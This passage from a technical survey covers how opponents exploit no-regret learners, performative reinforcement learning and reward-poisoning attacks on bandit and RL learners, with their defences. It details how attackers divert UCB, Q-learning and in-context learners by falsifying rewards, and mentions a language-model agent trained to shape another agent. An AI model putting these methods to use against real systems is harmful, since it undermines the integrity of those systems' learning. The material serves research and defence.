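$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(\pi(a_t)) - r_t(a_t) \,\big],$$

where $\pi$ names a replacement for every option and may leave some unchanged. The learner played Right only against Bottom, when Mid would have paid 1 instead of 0. Replacing Right with Mid would have gained it 4,950 points.

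The learner in this example is unusually decisive. Durmann and Kleber prove that if a learner sees only its own rewards, its $\gamma$ cannot shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. After 10,000 rounds that is 0.01, a hundred times the value used here. Multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.01 is also less decisive. At the halfway point, Left's lead of 50 makes it only 1.65 times as likely as Right. By my hand calculation, the opponent facing that rule loses about 4,400 points in the first half and gains about 9,500 in the second, an average of about 0.5 per round, which is still well above 0.

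The plan also works only once. If the game continued after round 10,000, playing Bottom would push Mid into the lead, and the opponent would then lose 2 per round. Going back to Top would raise Left by only 0.01 per round, so Left would need 495,000 rounds to recover. The opponent therefore has to know when the game ends or be free to leave.

### Where the Stackelberg value is a ceiling

In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, ordinary low regret is enough to hold the opponent to its Stackelberg value. The learner earns at least roughly what it would have earned by always playing the best single reply to the opponent's overall mix of moves. That leaves the opponent with at most roughly what it would have earned by committing to that mix. Fraud is not constant-sum, because refusing an honest customer loses the shop money without earning the ring any.

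A learner with only two actions is also safe, because low ordinary regret then implies low swap regret. Such a learner could replace the first action with the second, replace the second with the first, or exchange the two. Ordinary regret covers both replacements, because each amounts to playing one action throughout, and the gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the replacements. A shop with two filters falls under this exception, but the ceiling limits what the ring can take and does not protect the shop's earnings. The always-lenient shop described earlier had two filters and no ordinary regret, yet it earned almost nothing.

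In any game of this kind, low swap regret protects a learner by limiting the opponent's average payoff to about the Stackelberg value. Across the rounds where the learner plays a given action, the opponent uses some mix of moves. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action must be close to the best reply to that mix, because otherwise it would have done better by playing another action in all those rounds. The opponent's average payoff in those rounds is then about what it could have earned by committing to the mix, which is at most the Stackelberg value. In the example, the rounds where the learner plays Right break this condition, because Right is a poor reply to Bottom.

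*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how a no-swap-regret learner would escape. The learner keeps a separate tally for each action it plays. When it moves to Right, it starts a new tally in which Mid begins at zero instead of −4,950, so Mid soon looks better and the opponent starts losing 2 per round. Blum and Mansour (2005) showed how to build such a learner by running one copy of an ordinary learning algorithm for each action.

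*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) shows that the simpler remedy of forgetting old data isn't enough. An opponent can still exploit a learner that has low ordinary regret on every stretch of rounds, however the opponent plays. In one three-by-three game, an opponent that changes its move each time such a learner becomes fully committed to an action earns about $T/2$ over $T$ rounds, compared with a Stackelberg total of $T/3$. Mansour and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to prevent exploitation, so any learner without it is exploitable in some game.

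The protection holds exactly only in the long run. Hartline gives a game in which a small amount of remaining swap regret lets the opponent gain far more than the learner loses. When the learner replies wrongly to one of the opponent's moves, it loses 0.01 and the opponent gains 1. If the learner's swap regret is still 0.005 per round, the opponent can earn up to 0.5 per round, even though the game's Stackelberg value is 0.

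An advertiser with a fixed budget must decide whether to spend now or save, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every sequence of events, let alone low swap regret. Fikioris and colleagues construct a learner that still prevents the opponent's total payoff from exceeding the appropriate Stackelberg total by more than order $\sqrt T$. It also has low regret if the opponent's mix of moves stays constant for long periods.

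Protecting each learner separately does not protect a group of learners facing the same opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes sellers whose pricing programs all deal with one marketplace owner. Even if every program has low swap regret, the owner may profit from changing its behaviour over time. The paper constructs programs that together prevent this, but they must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every round. The paper also proves that some such computation is unavoidable in general, and computer scientists know of no efficient method for it.

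### A seller and a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues found the same weakness in auctions before Deng and colleagues studied general games. In each round, a seller offers one item to a single buyer, whose value for it changes at random. In their example, the value is 1/4 in 50% of rounds, 1/2 in 25% and 1 in 25%. Over 12,000 rounds, the items are worth about 6,000 in total to the buyer, and the best fixed price earns the seller 3,000.

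The seller can do better by giving the item away first. Suppose the buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. Winning is free for the first 6,000 rounds and costs 1 for the last 6,000. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate running total for each of its possible values.

- When its value is 1/4, each free item earns it 1/4 and each paid one loses it 3/4. The credit from the free period lasts until round 8,000.
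- When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 per free item and then loses 1/2 per paid one, so the credit lasts to the end.
- When its value is 1, it never loses by bidding.

The buyer therefore pays 1 in every round from 6,001 to 8,000 and in about half of the remaining 4,000 rounds, which earns the seller 4,000. The seller can earn more by adding more possible bids, each free at first and expensive later. If it times the changes well, the buyer takes the item in nearly every round and ends with almost no surplus, and the seller's revenue approaches the full 6,000. The same schedule works for every distribution of values, and the seller can write it before the first round.

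*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

The seller can extract the full value only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never does, the seller in the example can still earn 3,500 by demanding 1/2 for the first 4,000 rounds and then accepting 1/4. When the buyer's value is 1, it keeps bidding 1/2 until the end, because the total payoff from bidding 1/4 takes all 12,000 rounds to catch up with the total from bidding 1/2.

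Braverman and colleagues also give the buyer a defence. When its value is 1/2, it compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does when its value is 1/4. That comparison would have led it to stop paying at round 8,000. A buyer that learns from such comparisons limits the seller's revenue to about what the best fixed price would earn. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) obtains similar protection from any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, by having it adjust the share of values that receives each bid instead of the bid for each value. If all bidders do this, the seller's revenue exceeds that of the best one-round auction by at most an amount of order $\sqrt T$.

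Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, study a mean-based learner bidding against one rival in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The rival can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg value if what the item is worth to the learner is private and varies, but not if it is constant and public.

Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing as evidence that real bidders learn in a similar way. The advertisers' bids were largely consistent with low regret, but low regret does not imply mean-based learning, and the study does not show that anyone exploited the bidders.

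### Computing the best plan

A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals. Each of the opponent's moves pushes those totals in a known direction, so Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's problem as steering them along the most profitable path. They left open how to find that path.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved, in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, that for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm with a running time polynomial in $T$ can come within $cT$ of the best possible total against multiplicative weights in every game. The result assumes that P ≠ NP (some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve). The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game, so a near-optimal plan for the game would give a near-optimal tour.

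Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to a broad range of mean-based learners and to opponents that can randomise. In their construction, the opponent must first make an option attractive to the learner and then profit when the learner chooses it. Some options interfere with one another, so the hard part is choosing a compatible set. This difficulty disappears in zero-sum games, where an opponent that plays its best reply to the learner's current probabilities in every round earns a payoff within the learner's regret bound of the optimum.

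This hardness gives a learner little protection. In the games used in the proofs, the number of moves grows with $T$, and the constant $c$ may be small, so the results do not rule out efficient plans that capture most of the available gain. Auctions have enough structure for such plans, and in the three-column game the opponent needs only one well-timed switch.

Trial and error may also be enough for an opponent to profit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent trained to influence another learning agent outscored it in all three repeated games tested. Without that training, extra information about past play did not produce the effect.

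### What the opponent has to know

For the switch from Top to Bottom, the opponent needs to know both payoff tables, the length of the game and that the learner is mean-based. It doesn't need to know the exact algorithm or the learner's random draws, or to watch the learner play. Braverman and colleagues' seller needs less information, because it sets the prices itself and its schedule doesn't depend on the buyer's values. Assos and colleagues give the opponent both payoff tables and the learner's exact step size, but it still can't find the best plan.

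A real opponent often does not know the learner's payoffs. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case. Earlier work showed that against some mean-based learners, even finding a strategy that earns close to the Stackelberg value can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the opponent's moves. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) contrasts these learners with ones that forget quickly, whose current play shows their best reply. A learner with a long memory is still responding to old rounds, so the opponent has to test each strategy for long enough to outweigh them. Low swap regret also removes this obstacle, so although it caps what the opponent can earn, it makes the Stackelberg strategy quicker to find.

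Handina and colleagues give the opponent machine-learned advice, either a simulator of the learner or a prediction of its payoffs. If the simulator is accurate enough, the number of interactions needed falls from exponential to polynomial, even counting queries to the simulator. The opponent's resulting strategy earns the Stackelberg value minus a margin for the simulator's error. The result does not show how to exceed that value by luring the learner, as the opponent does in the three-column game.

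Handina and colleagues prove that an opponent using a payoff prediction cannot, in general, guarantee itself both near-Stackelberg earnings when the prediction is accurate and low regret when it is not. In games with two moves on each side, it can do so by trying strategies slightly to either side of the one the prediction recommends and checking whether the learner's reply changes. In larger games, checking the recommended strategy can take as long as finding the strategy without a prediction. In the paper's simulation of park rangers who use predictions of poachers' payoffs, the rangers did better with a correct prediction and fell back on a safer strategy with a wrong one, but this was a single illustrative setting.

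A fraud ring can see whether the shop approves the ring's orders, but not the shop's margins, other customers' orders or the program's running totals, so it knows much less than the opponents in most of these proofs. A marketplace owner or an auctioneer is closer to those opponents because it records every bid and sets the rules that determine the payoffs.

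## When the rules change in response to the policy

An opponent can reduce a learner's reward without trying to exploit the learner. When companies make heavy use of a permitted tax scheme, the tax authority has a reason to narrow it, which would reduce the companies' savings, and it can do so without knowing how the companies learn. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models such cases, in which the deployed policy changes the environment's rewards and dynamics. It adapts its model from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that change the data the predictor later trains on.

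In the model, each policy $\pi$ produces its own environment, with its own rewards and probabilities of moving between states. The environment responds only to the policy now in use, as the shortest-memory opponents described earlier do. Let $V(\pi \mid \pi')$ be the total discounted reward that $\pi$ would earn in the environment that $\pi'$ produces.

A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ is the best one for the environment it produces:

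$$V(\pi_S \mid \pi_S) \ge V(\pi \mid \pi_S) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

A performatively optimal policy $\pi_P$ is the best one once the response is counted:

$$V(\pi_P \mid \pi_P) \ge V(\pi \mid \pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

A stable policy can be far from the optimal one. In the online shop example, the lenient filter is stable because the strict filter would earn no more on the orders that leniency attracts. The strict filter is optimal, but it isn't stable because the lenient filter would earn more while the ring stays away. Stability is based on the same comparison as ordinary regret, while optimality is based on the same comparison as policy regret.

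A stable policy can yield less reward than the best policy even without an adversary. In Mandal and colleagues' own example, a learner chooses between two actions, and choosing the first more often lowers its reward and raises the second's. Always choosing the second is stable and yields a reward of 0.5 per step. Choosing the first a quarter of the time yields up to about 0.53, because it raises the reward for choosing the second the rest of the time.

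### A permitted tax scheme

The following example is invented. A company's program sets the intensity $x$, between 0 and 1, with which the company uses a permitted tax scheme. The authority's pushback is $y = ex$, where $e$ measures how strongly it reacts. The company's payoff is

$$x(1-y) - \frac{x^2}{2},$$

where the last term is the cost of running the scheme.

The program learns by repeated retraining. It deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, then finds and deploys the best policy for that environment. If it treats the last $y$ as fixed, its best choice is $x = 1 - y$, so an intensity of $x$ is followed by $1 - ex$, or by 0 if that is negative. With $e = 0.5$ and a start at full intensity, the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on. The distance from the stable point halves with each retraining and falls below 0.01 after six.

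| | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable intensity, $1/(1+e)$ | 0.667 | 0.455 |
| Payoff at the stable intensity | 0.222 | 0.103 |
| Optimal intensity, $1/(1+2e)$ | 0.5 | 0.294 |
| Payoff at the optimal intensity | 0.25 | 0.147 |
| Result of repeated retraining | settles at 0.667 | ends up flipping between 0 and 1 |

The company overuses the scheme at the stable point because it treats the pushback as fixed rather than as a result of its own conduct. With $e = 1.2$, it does not settle at all. A company that starts at 0.5, close to the stable point, overshoots by 20 per cent more each time and reaches zero in the fourteenth round. It then alternates between ignoring the scheme, which earns 0, and using it fully, which loses 0.7.

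Those figures assume that the authority reacts within the round. If it took a full round to react, the company would earn 0.5 in each round of full use, before the pushback arrived, and nothing in the next. That averages 0.25 a round, more than any constant intensity can earn, so the flipping that looks like a failure of learning would be a profitable way to exploit the authority's delay.

### When retraining settles

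Retraining settles in the tax example when $e$ is below 1. More generally, retraining converges to a unique stable point if the environment's sensitivity to the model is below a threshold, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). The threshold is higher when the learner's objective curves sharply around its best choice, because a change in the data then moves that choice less. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that well above the threshold, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

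Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the policy also affects which states the learner can reach. Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that a change in occupancy changes the rewards by at most $\epsilon_r$ times as much and the transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_p$ times as much. They also subtract a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum d(s,a)^2$ from the reward, which favours policies that spread their visits evenly. With $S$ states and a discount factor $\gamma$, retraining is certain to converge if

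$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

This requirement can make the penalty so large that the reward has almost no effect on what the learner does. With four states, three actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, fixed transitions and $\epsilon_r = 0.01$, the penalty coefficient must exceed 19,200, which makes the penalty at least 80,000. Total reward can't exceed 10 if the reward at each step is at most 1.

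Mandal and colleagues' simulations suggest that the bound is far too cautious in practice. One program steered an agent across a grid while other simulated players could override its moves, though doing so reduced their own reward. With a penalty coefficient of only 1, retraining converged when the other players adjusted gradually to the program's policy, but not when they switched sharply between responses. When their response was moderately smooth, retraining converged only if the coefficient was large enough.

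In the tax example, a penalty of $\lambda x^2/2$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ stops the flipping at $e = 1.2$. The company settles at 0.370 and earns 0.137 before the penalty, more than at the original stable point. A penalty with $\lambda = e$ would bring it exactly to the optimum, but choosing that value requires knowing how the authority reacts. The flipping also stops if the company moves only halfway towards its best reply each time, and it soon settles at the original stable point, 0.455. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for small steps, again with a penalty and a limit on sensitivity.

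Institutions may also adjust over several rounds. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. Retraining still converges to a stable policy under a comparable condition on the penalty.

### Learning the response as well

To reach the optimum, a learner has to find out how the environment changes when its policy does. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) introduced the first method that provably reaches the optimum in a number of steps polynomial in the accuracy required. The method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and measures the reward of each version in the environment that version produces. The difference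 shows which version earns more reward once the environment has responded. The method averages many such comparisons and moves the policy a small step in the direction of higher estimated reward.

At the stable intensity of 0.667 with $e = 0.5$, the company would try intensities of 0.717 and 0.617. Once the authority has responded to each, the company earns 0.203 at the higher intensity and 0.236 at the lower one, so it keeps reducing its use of the scheme until the intensity reaches 0.5. Retraining never makes this comparison, because it evaluates every alternative against the same pushback.

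The guarantee has demanding conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to the policy, at a rate that also changes smoothly, and every policy must visit every state often enough. Chen and Huang also add a bonus for random choice, which must be strong relative to the environment's response, so the policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus. In their simulation, the method beat repeated retraining with and without the bonus.

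The method is also slow. The number of policy evaluations it needs grows with the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 evaluations, and the authority has to react to each trial policy before the evaluation is valid. A recommendation system might gather that many responses from its users, but a company that waits for annual tax changes cannot. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) develops another method that accounts for the response, by extending the standard formula for how a small policy change affects reward.

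### Responses and false records

The learner may also see a distorted record of the response. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary replace the rewards and next states in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records, with no limit on the size of the false rewards. For estimates that involve rewards, their method takes the median, keeps the $1-\epsilon$ share of values closest to it and averages those. A plain average is enough for the other estimates. If 99 records show 0.5 and one false record shows 15, the plain average is 0.645, while the trimmed average is 0.5.

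With this correction, retraining ends near a stable policy. The part of the remaining distance caused by corruption is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of corrupted records, so reducing that share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent halves it. In simulations on an eight-by-eight grid with 1 per cent of records corrupted, larger false rewards made ordinary retraining fluctuate more but hardly affected the corrected version. A larger share of corrupted records harmed both.

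The model separates the environment's response from the adversary's corruption, but a learner can't always tell them apart from the records. Suppose an authority audits 1 per cent of the companies that use a scheme and fines them heavily. Those fines are a real response to the policy, but in the data they look like a few enormous false losses. A method that trims the most extreme 1 per cent of losses would remove the fines and make the scheme look safe.

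### Thresholds

Many institutions act only when a number crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the example of public schools, which often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change a pupil's outcome.

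Suppose the tax authority ignores the scheme up to an intensity of 0.6 and cancels its whole benefit above that, so $y$ jumps from 0 to 1. The company's best choice is 1 without pushback and 0 with it, so no intensity is stable and retraining alternates between the two indefinitely. The optimum is 0.6, the highest intensity the authority ignores, where the company earns 0.42.

Farina and Perdomo show that a learner does not need smoothness if it randomises over several models. If a deterministic learner has sublinear ordinary regret, picking at random among the models it has used gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have done better on average on the data those models produced. This holds however the population responds. A learner that retrains on all its past data, instead of only the latest round, meets the regret condition if its objective is curved enough.

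In the threshold example, a company that does this soon hovers around 0.6. It crosses the threshold in about 40 per cent of rounds and earns 0.18 on average, less than half what it would earn by staying at 0.6. This mixture of intensities is stable because no fixed intensity would earn more against an average pushback of 0.4. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can be the worst one available, and they leave open when a stable solution is also optimal.

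Randomising is not enough when the policy also changes the transitions between states. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves this with a chain of steps that the learner must survive to earn any reward. Each step offers a safe action and a risky one. The environment has two versions that differ in which action is safe, and the learner always gets the version in which its policy survives less often.

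Suppose the chain has ten steps and the risky action survives each one 80 per cent of the time. A learner that mixes the actions evenly survives the whole chain 35 per cent of the time, and no policy can do better in the environment it produces. But in either version of the environment, one of the two single-action policies always survives and the other survives 11 per cent of the time, so the two average 55 per cent. Whatever mixture the learner uses, at least one of these two policies therefore looks at least 20 percentage points better in hindsight, so no mixture is stable even though an optimal one exists. If the learner switched to the policy that looked better, the environment would switch too, and survival would fall to 11 per cent.

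Mandal shows that a weaker property, local stability, is always achievable. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies reach it, ignoring that an alternative policy would reach different states. Full stability requires a limit $\epsilon_P$ on how far any policy can move the transition probabilities from a fixed reference, although they can change arbitrarily within that range. Even then, a gap of up to $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ may remain. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, that is 9 out of a possible 10 points, so the guarantee is very weak. Mandal also proves that a gap of at least about 0.01 is unavoidable in some problems with these values, but only for learners with a limited number of trials.

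### Authorities compared with adversaries

Mandal observes that the usual smoothness assumptions are hard to verify. The model also assumes that a company that returns to its old policy gets its old environment back, which is doubtful when the response comes from a tax authority. A legislature that has abolished a scheme seldom restores it just because one company has become more restrained, so a company that tries full intensity to see what happens may lose the scheme for good. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on the whole history, but they guarantee only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose, and that comparison leaves out the loss of the scheme.

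An authority also responds to more than one company. If three companies use the scheme from the same starting position and the pushback is half of their combined intensity, each retrains against $y = 1.5x$. They flip between 0 and 1 together, although any one alone would have settled at 0.667. A company that estimated the authority's reaction from its own data could not tell its own effect from the others'.

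An authority is easier to deal with than an adversary in another respect. In Mandal's chain, the environment is always the version that hurts the learner most, whereas a tax authority wants revenue or compliance, not to harm the company. In the smooth tax example with $e = 0.5$, moving from the stable intensity to the optimal one reduces use of the scheme by a quarter and raises the company's payoff from 0.222 to 0.25. If the authority wants less use of the scheme, both sides gain, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

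In the threshold example, however, the best policy is to stop just short of the line. An authority that noticed companies clustering at 0.6 would have a reason to move the line, and if it did, the response the companies had learned would no longer apply. Performative reinforcement learning cannot predict such a move because, as Pollatos and colleagues note, it does not model the responders as players with their own aims.

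## Experiments in which the reward is tampered with

Reward tampering is easy to simulate because the experimenter knows both the true rewards and the false ones. A typical experiment has a simulated learner, an attacker that can alter rewards before the learner receives them, and a measure of how much the learner's choices change. The attacker has a budget, which may limit the total amount of alteration, the size of each alteration, or the share of rewards it can alter. When results seem to conflict, the experiments have often used different kinds of budget.

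### Two observations against ten million rounds

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential early experiment with an attacker placed between a bandit learner and the world. The attacker sees which option the learner chose and the reward it earned, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior option nearly always, and doesn't know the options' true average rewards.

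The experiments used two common algorithms. Epsilon-greedy chooses the option with the best average reward so far, except in a shrinking share of rounds when it chooses at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average and chooses the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the learner tries the option more often.

With two options, epsilon-greedy chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB chose the worse one in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. The total change to the rewards grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

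UCB is vulnerable because of the way it explores. Its margin in this experiment is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards, $t$ is the round and $N$ is how often the learner has tried the option. If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the learner has tried the better option twice, the margin is only about 0.85 even in round ten million. If the attacker has pushed that option's average more than 0.85 below the other's, the learner will not have tried it again by then. If the better option really earns 0.1 more, this takes a total alteration of about 1.9 points. The margin allows for ordinary bad luck, but noise alone would almost never produce two results that low.

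The attack also requires little tampering because the attacker lowers the rewards of the other options instead of raising those of the option it wants chosen. It has to change a reward only when the learner chooses another option, which soon becomes rare. Raising the target option's rewards would require a change in almost every round.

Jun and colleagues allowed alterations of any size. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) makes a similar assumption and gives an attack whose total alteration to the rewards grows only with $\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Going from ten thousand rounds to ten million then raises the total by about a third. But many systems score results on a fixed scale, where an alteration of 1.9 points may be impossible.

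Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, keep every reward between 0 and 1. They prove that UCB then tries each option at least $\log(t/2)$ times in $t$ rounds, whatever rewards it receives, which is about 13 times in a million rounds. The attacker has to keep altering rewards as UCB retries the options, so defeating UCB takes a total alteration of order $\log T$. That amount is also enough to defeat any algorithm whose regret without an attack is of order $\log T$. Keeping rewards within a fixed range therefore increases the alteration an attacker needs, but the total is still very small compared with the number of rounds.

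### Making the damage proportional to the tampering

EXP3 can withstand a few false rewards at the start, but its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ even when almost none of the rewards have been tampered with. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) wanted an algorithm that learns quickly from untampered data and gets worse only gradually as tampering increases. They measure tampering by $C$, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward.

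One algorithm runs several copies of a simple learner in parallel and picks one at random to make each choice, using some copies often and others rarely. A copy used in one round out of 1,000 receives only about 1 of every 1,000 points of corruption. That copy learns slowly, and the faster copies make most of the choices in the meantime. When a slower copy rules out an option, the faster ones must drop it too, so early tampering can mislead them only until a slower copy has learned enough to correct them.

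This algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $C$, and the designer does not need to know $C$. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that the regret of any algorithm with logarithmic regret on honest data grows in roughly this way in some cases.

Their bound, however, multiplies the corruption by other terms. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced its effect to a separate term of order $KC$, where $K$ is the number of options. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes this additive form as the standard benchmark since then. With two options whose averages differ by 0.1, a million rounds and $C = 100$, the corruption adds about 29,000 points to the first bound and 200 to the second, ignoring constants. To make the second learner lose 50,000 points,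 an attacker would need to alter rewards by about 25,000 in total, whereas a few dozen points could divert ordinary UCB.

Both guarantees assume that the attacker commits to its alterations before the learner draws its choice, but the attackers in Jun and colleagues' experiments act afterwards. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why the order matters for learners that use importance weighting. For example, if such a learner picks an option with probability 0.01, it counts each reward from that option 100 times.

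- An attacker that has to commit first spends one point in each of about 100 rounds before the learner picks the option once. It moves the estimate by 100 for 100 points.
- An attacker that sees the choice first waits for that round, spends one point and moves the estimate by the same 100.

Di and Gu's algorithm limits this amplification. When rewards depend linearly on $d$ features, its regret against the second kind of attacker is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000. Tampering that averages a thousandth of a point per round adds another 10,000. If the tampering averages a tenth of a point per round, the second term is a million, so the bound guarantees very little.

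The designer must also supply a limit on $C$ in advance, which would be hard for a shop worried about an insider. For general sets of actions, nobody has yet found an efficient way to reach this rate.

### Checking a sample of the rewards

An operator can also check some rewards at their source. The online shop could ask the bank directly about a sample of orders instead of trusting a file that an insider may have edited. Rangi and colleagues show that a learner that decides for itself when to check can restore logarithmic regret with on the order of $\log T$ checks, however much the attacker alters the rewards. They also show that no smaller order of checks is enough.

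Telling options apart takes more checks when their average rewards are close. Over a million rounds, each option needs roughly 1,400 untampered observations if the averages differ by 0.1, but about 140,000 if they differ by 0.01. An operator doesn't know the difference beforehand, so it can't be sure how many checks it will need.

An operator limited to $B$ checks over $T$ rounds cannot fully recover from unlimited tampering unless $B$ grows in proportion to $T$. Against an attacker that has a limited budget $C$ and commits before seeing the learner's choice, Rangi and colleagues achieve regret of about $C$ or $T/\sqrt B$, whichever is smaller. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, $T/\sqrt B$ is 10,000 points, and halving it takes four times as many checks. They left open whether limited checking can work efficiently against an attacker that sees the learner's choice first.

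Checking does not help when a fraud ring changes its tactics, because the resulting chargebacks are genuine.

### Attackers that track the learner

In a task with several states, the attacker can falsify rewards only in the states that the learner reaches. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of attacker. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. A fixed attacker alters each reward based only on the learner's current move, while an adaptive attacker also uses the estimates in the table.

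Zhang and colleagues' main example is a row of five cells with a goal at the right end. Each move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the learner should always go right. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell. They counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's table did not yet fit the attacker's aim.

Adaptive attackers were faster than fixed ones when both could change rewards by large amounts. With a limit of 2 on each change and rows of 3 to 12 cells, the fixed attacker's time grew exponentially with the length of the row, while the adaptive attacker's grew linearly. When the limit was 0.1 for both, the adaptive attackers did no better than the fixed ones. A fixed attacker with a limit of 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps, while an adaptive attacker with a limit of 1 needed about 30 and the best one needed 13,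 but the different limits make this comparison unfair.

The adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lead the learner to the cell that matters, whereas the fixed attacker has to wait for the learner to get there on its own.

Very small alterations to the reward never succeed. If the attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, it can change a long-run value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\Delta$ with the discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. In the leftmost cell, the values of the two actions differ by about 0.138. The attacker can close a gap of at most $20\Delta$ by raising one value and lowering the other, so it fails if $\Delta$ is below about 0.0069. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are further apart in value.

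The adaptive attacker knew the environment, the learning algorithm and the whole table of estimates. Even so, when it had to learn its strategy through standard deep reinforcement learning, it did not achieve all its aims in any of four tests. It succeeded only when it started from a strategy that the researchers had designed by hand.

### Training against simulated attackers

In-context reinforcement learning, a newer approach, lets a trained model adapt without changing its weights. The model reads a record of its past actions and rewards as part of its input, so a false reward can mislead it for as long as that reward stays in the record. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) tested one such model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on 500-round bandits with five options, whose true average rewards lay between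 0 and 1. The attacker could alter the reward in a random 40 per cent of rounds and aimed to lower the learner's true rewards, without promoting any particular option.

The defence was to train the model and a population of attackers at the same time. Each attacker learned to reduce the model's earnings in its own simulated task, while the model learned to identify the best option from the falsified records. A fixed attacker shifts each option's reward by a set amount, whereas an adaptive one takes earlier rounds into account. The table shows regret, which would be about 167 for a learner choosing at random.

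| Learner | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the defence | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Model trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Model trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. The robust version of UCB ignores the highest and lowest rewards from each option.

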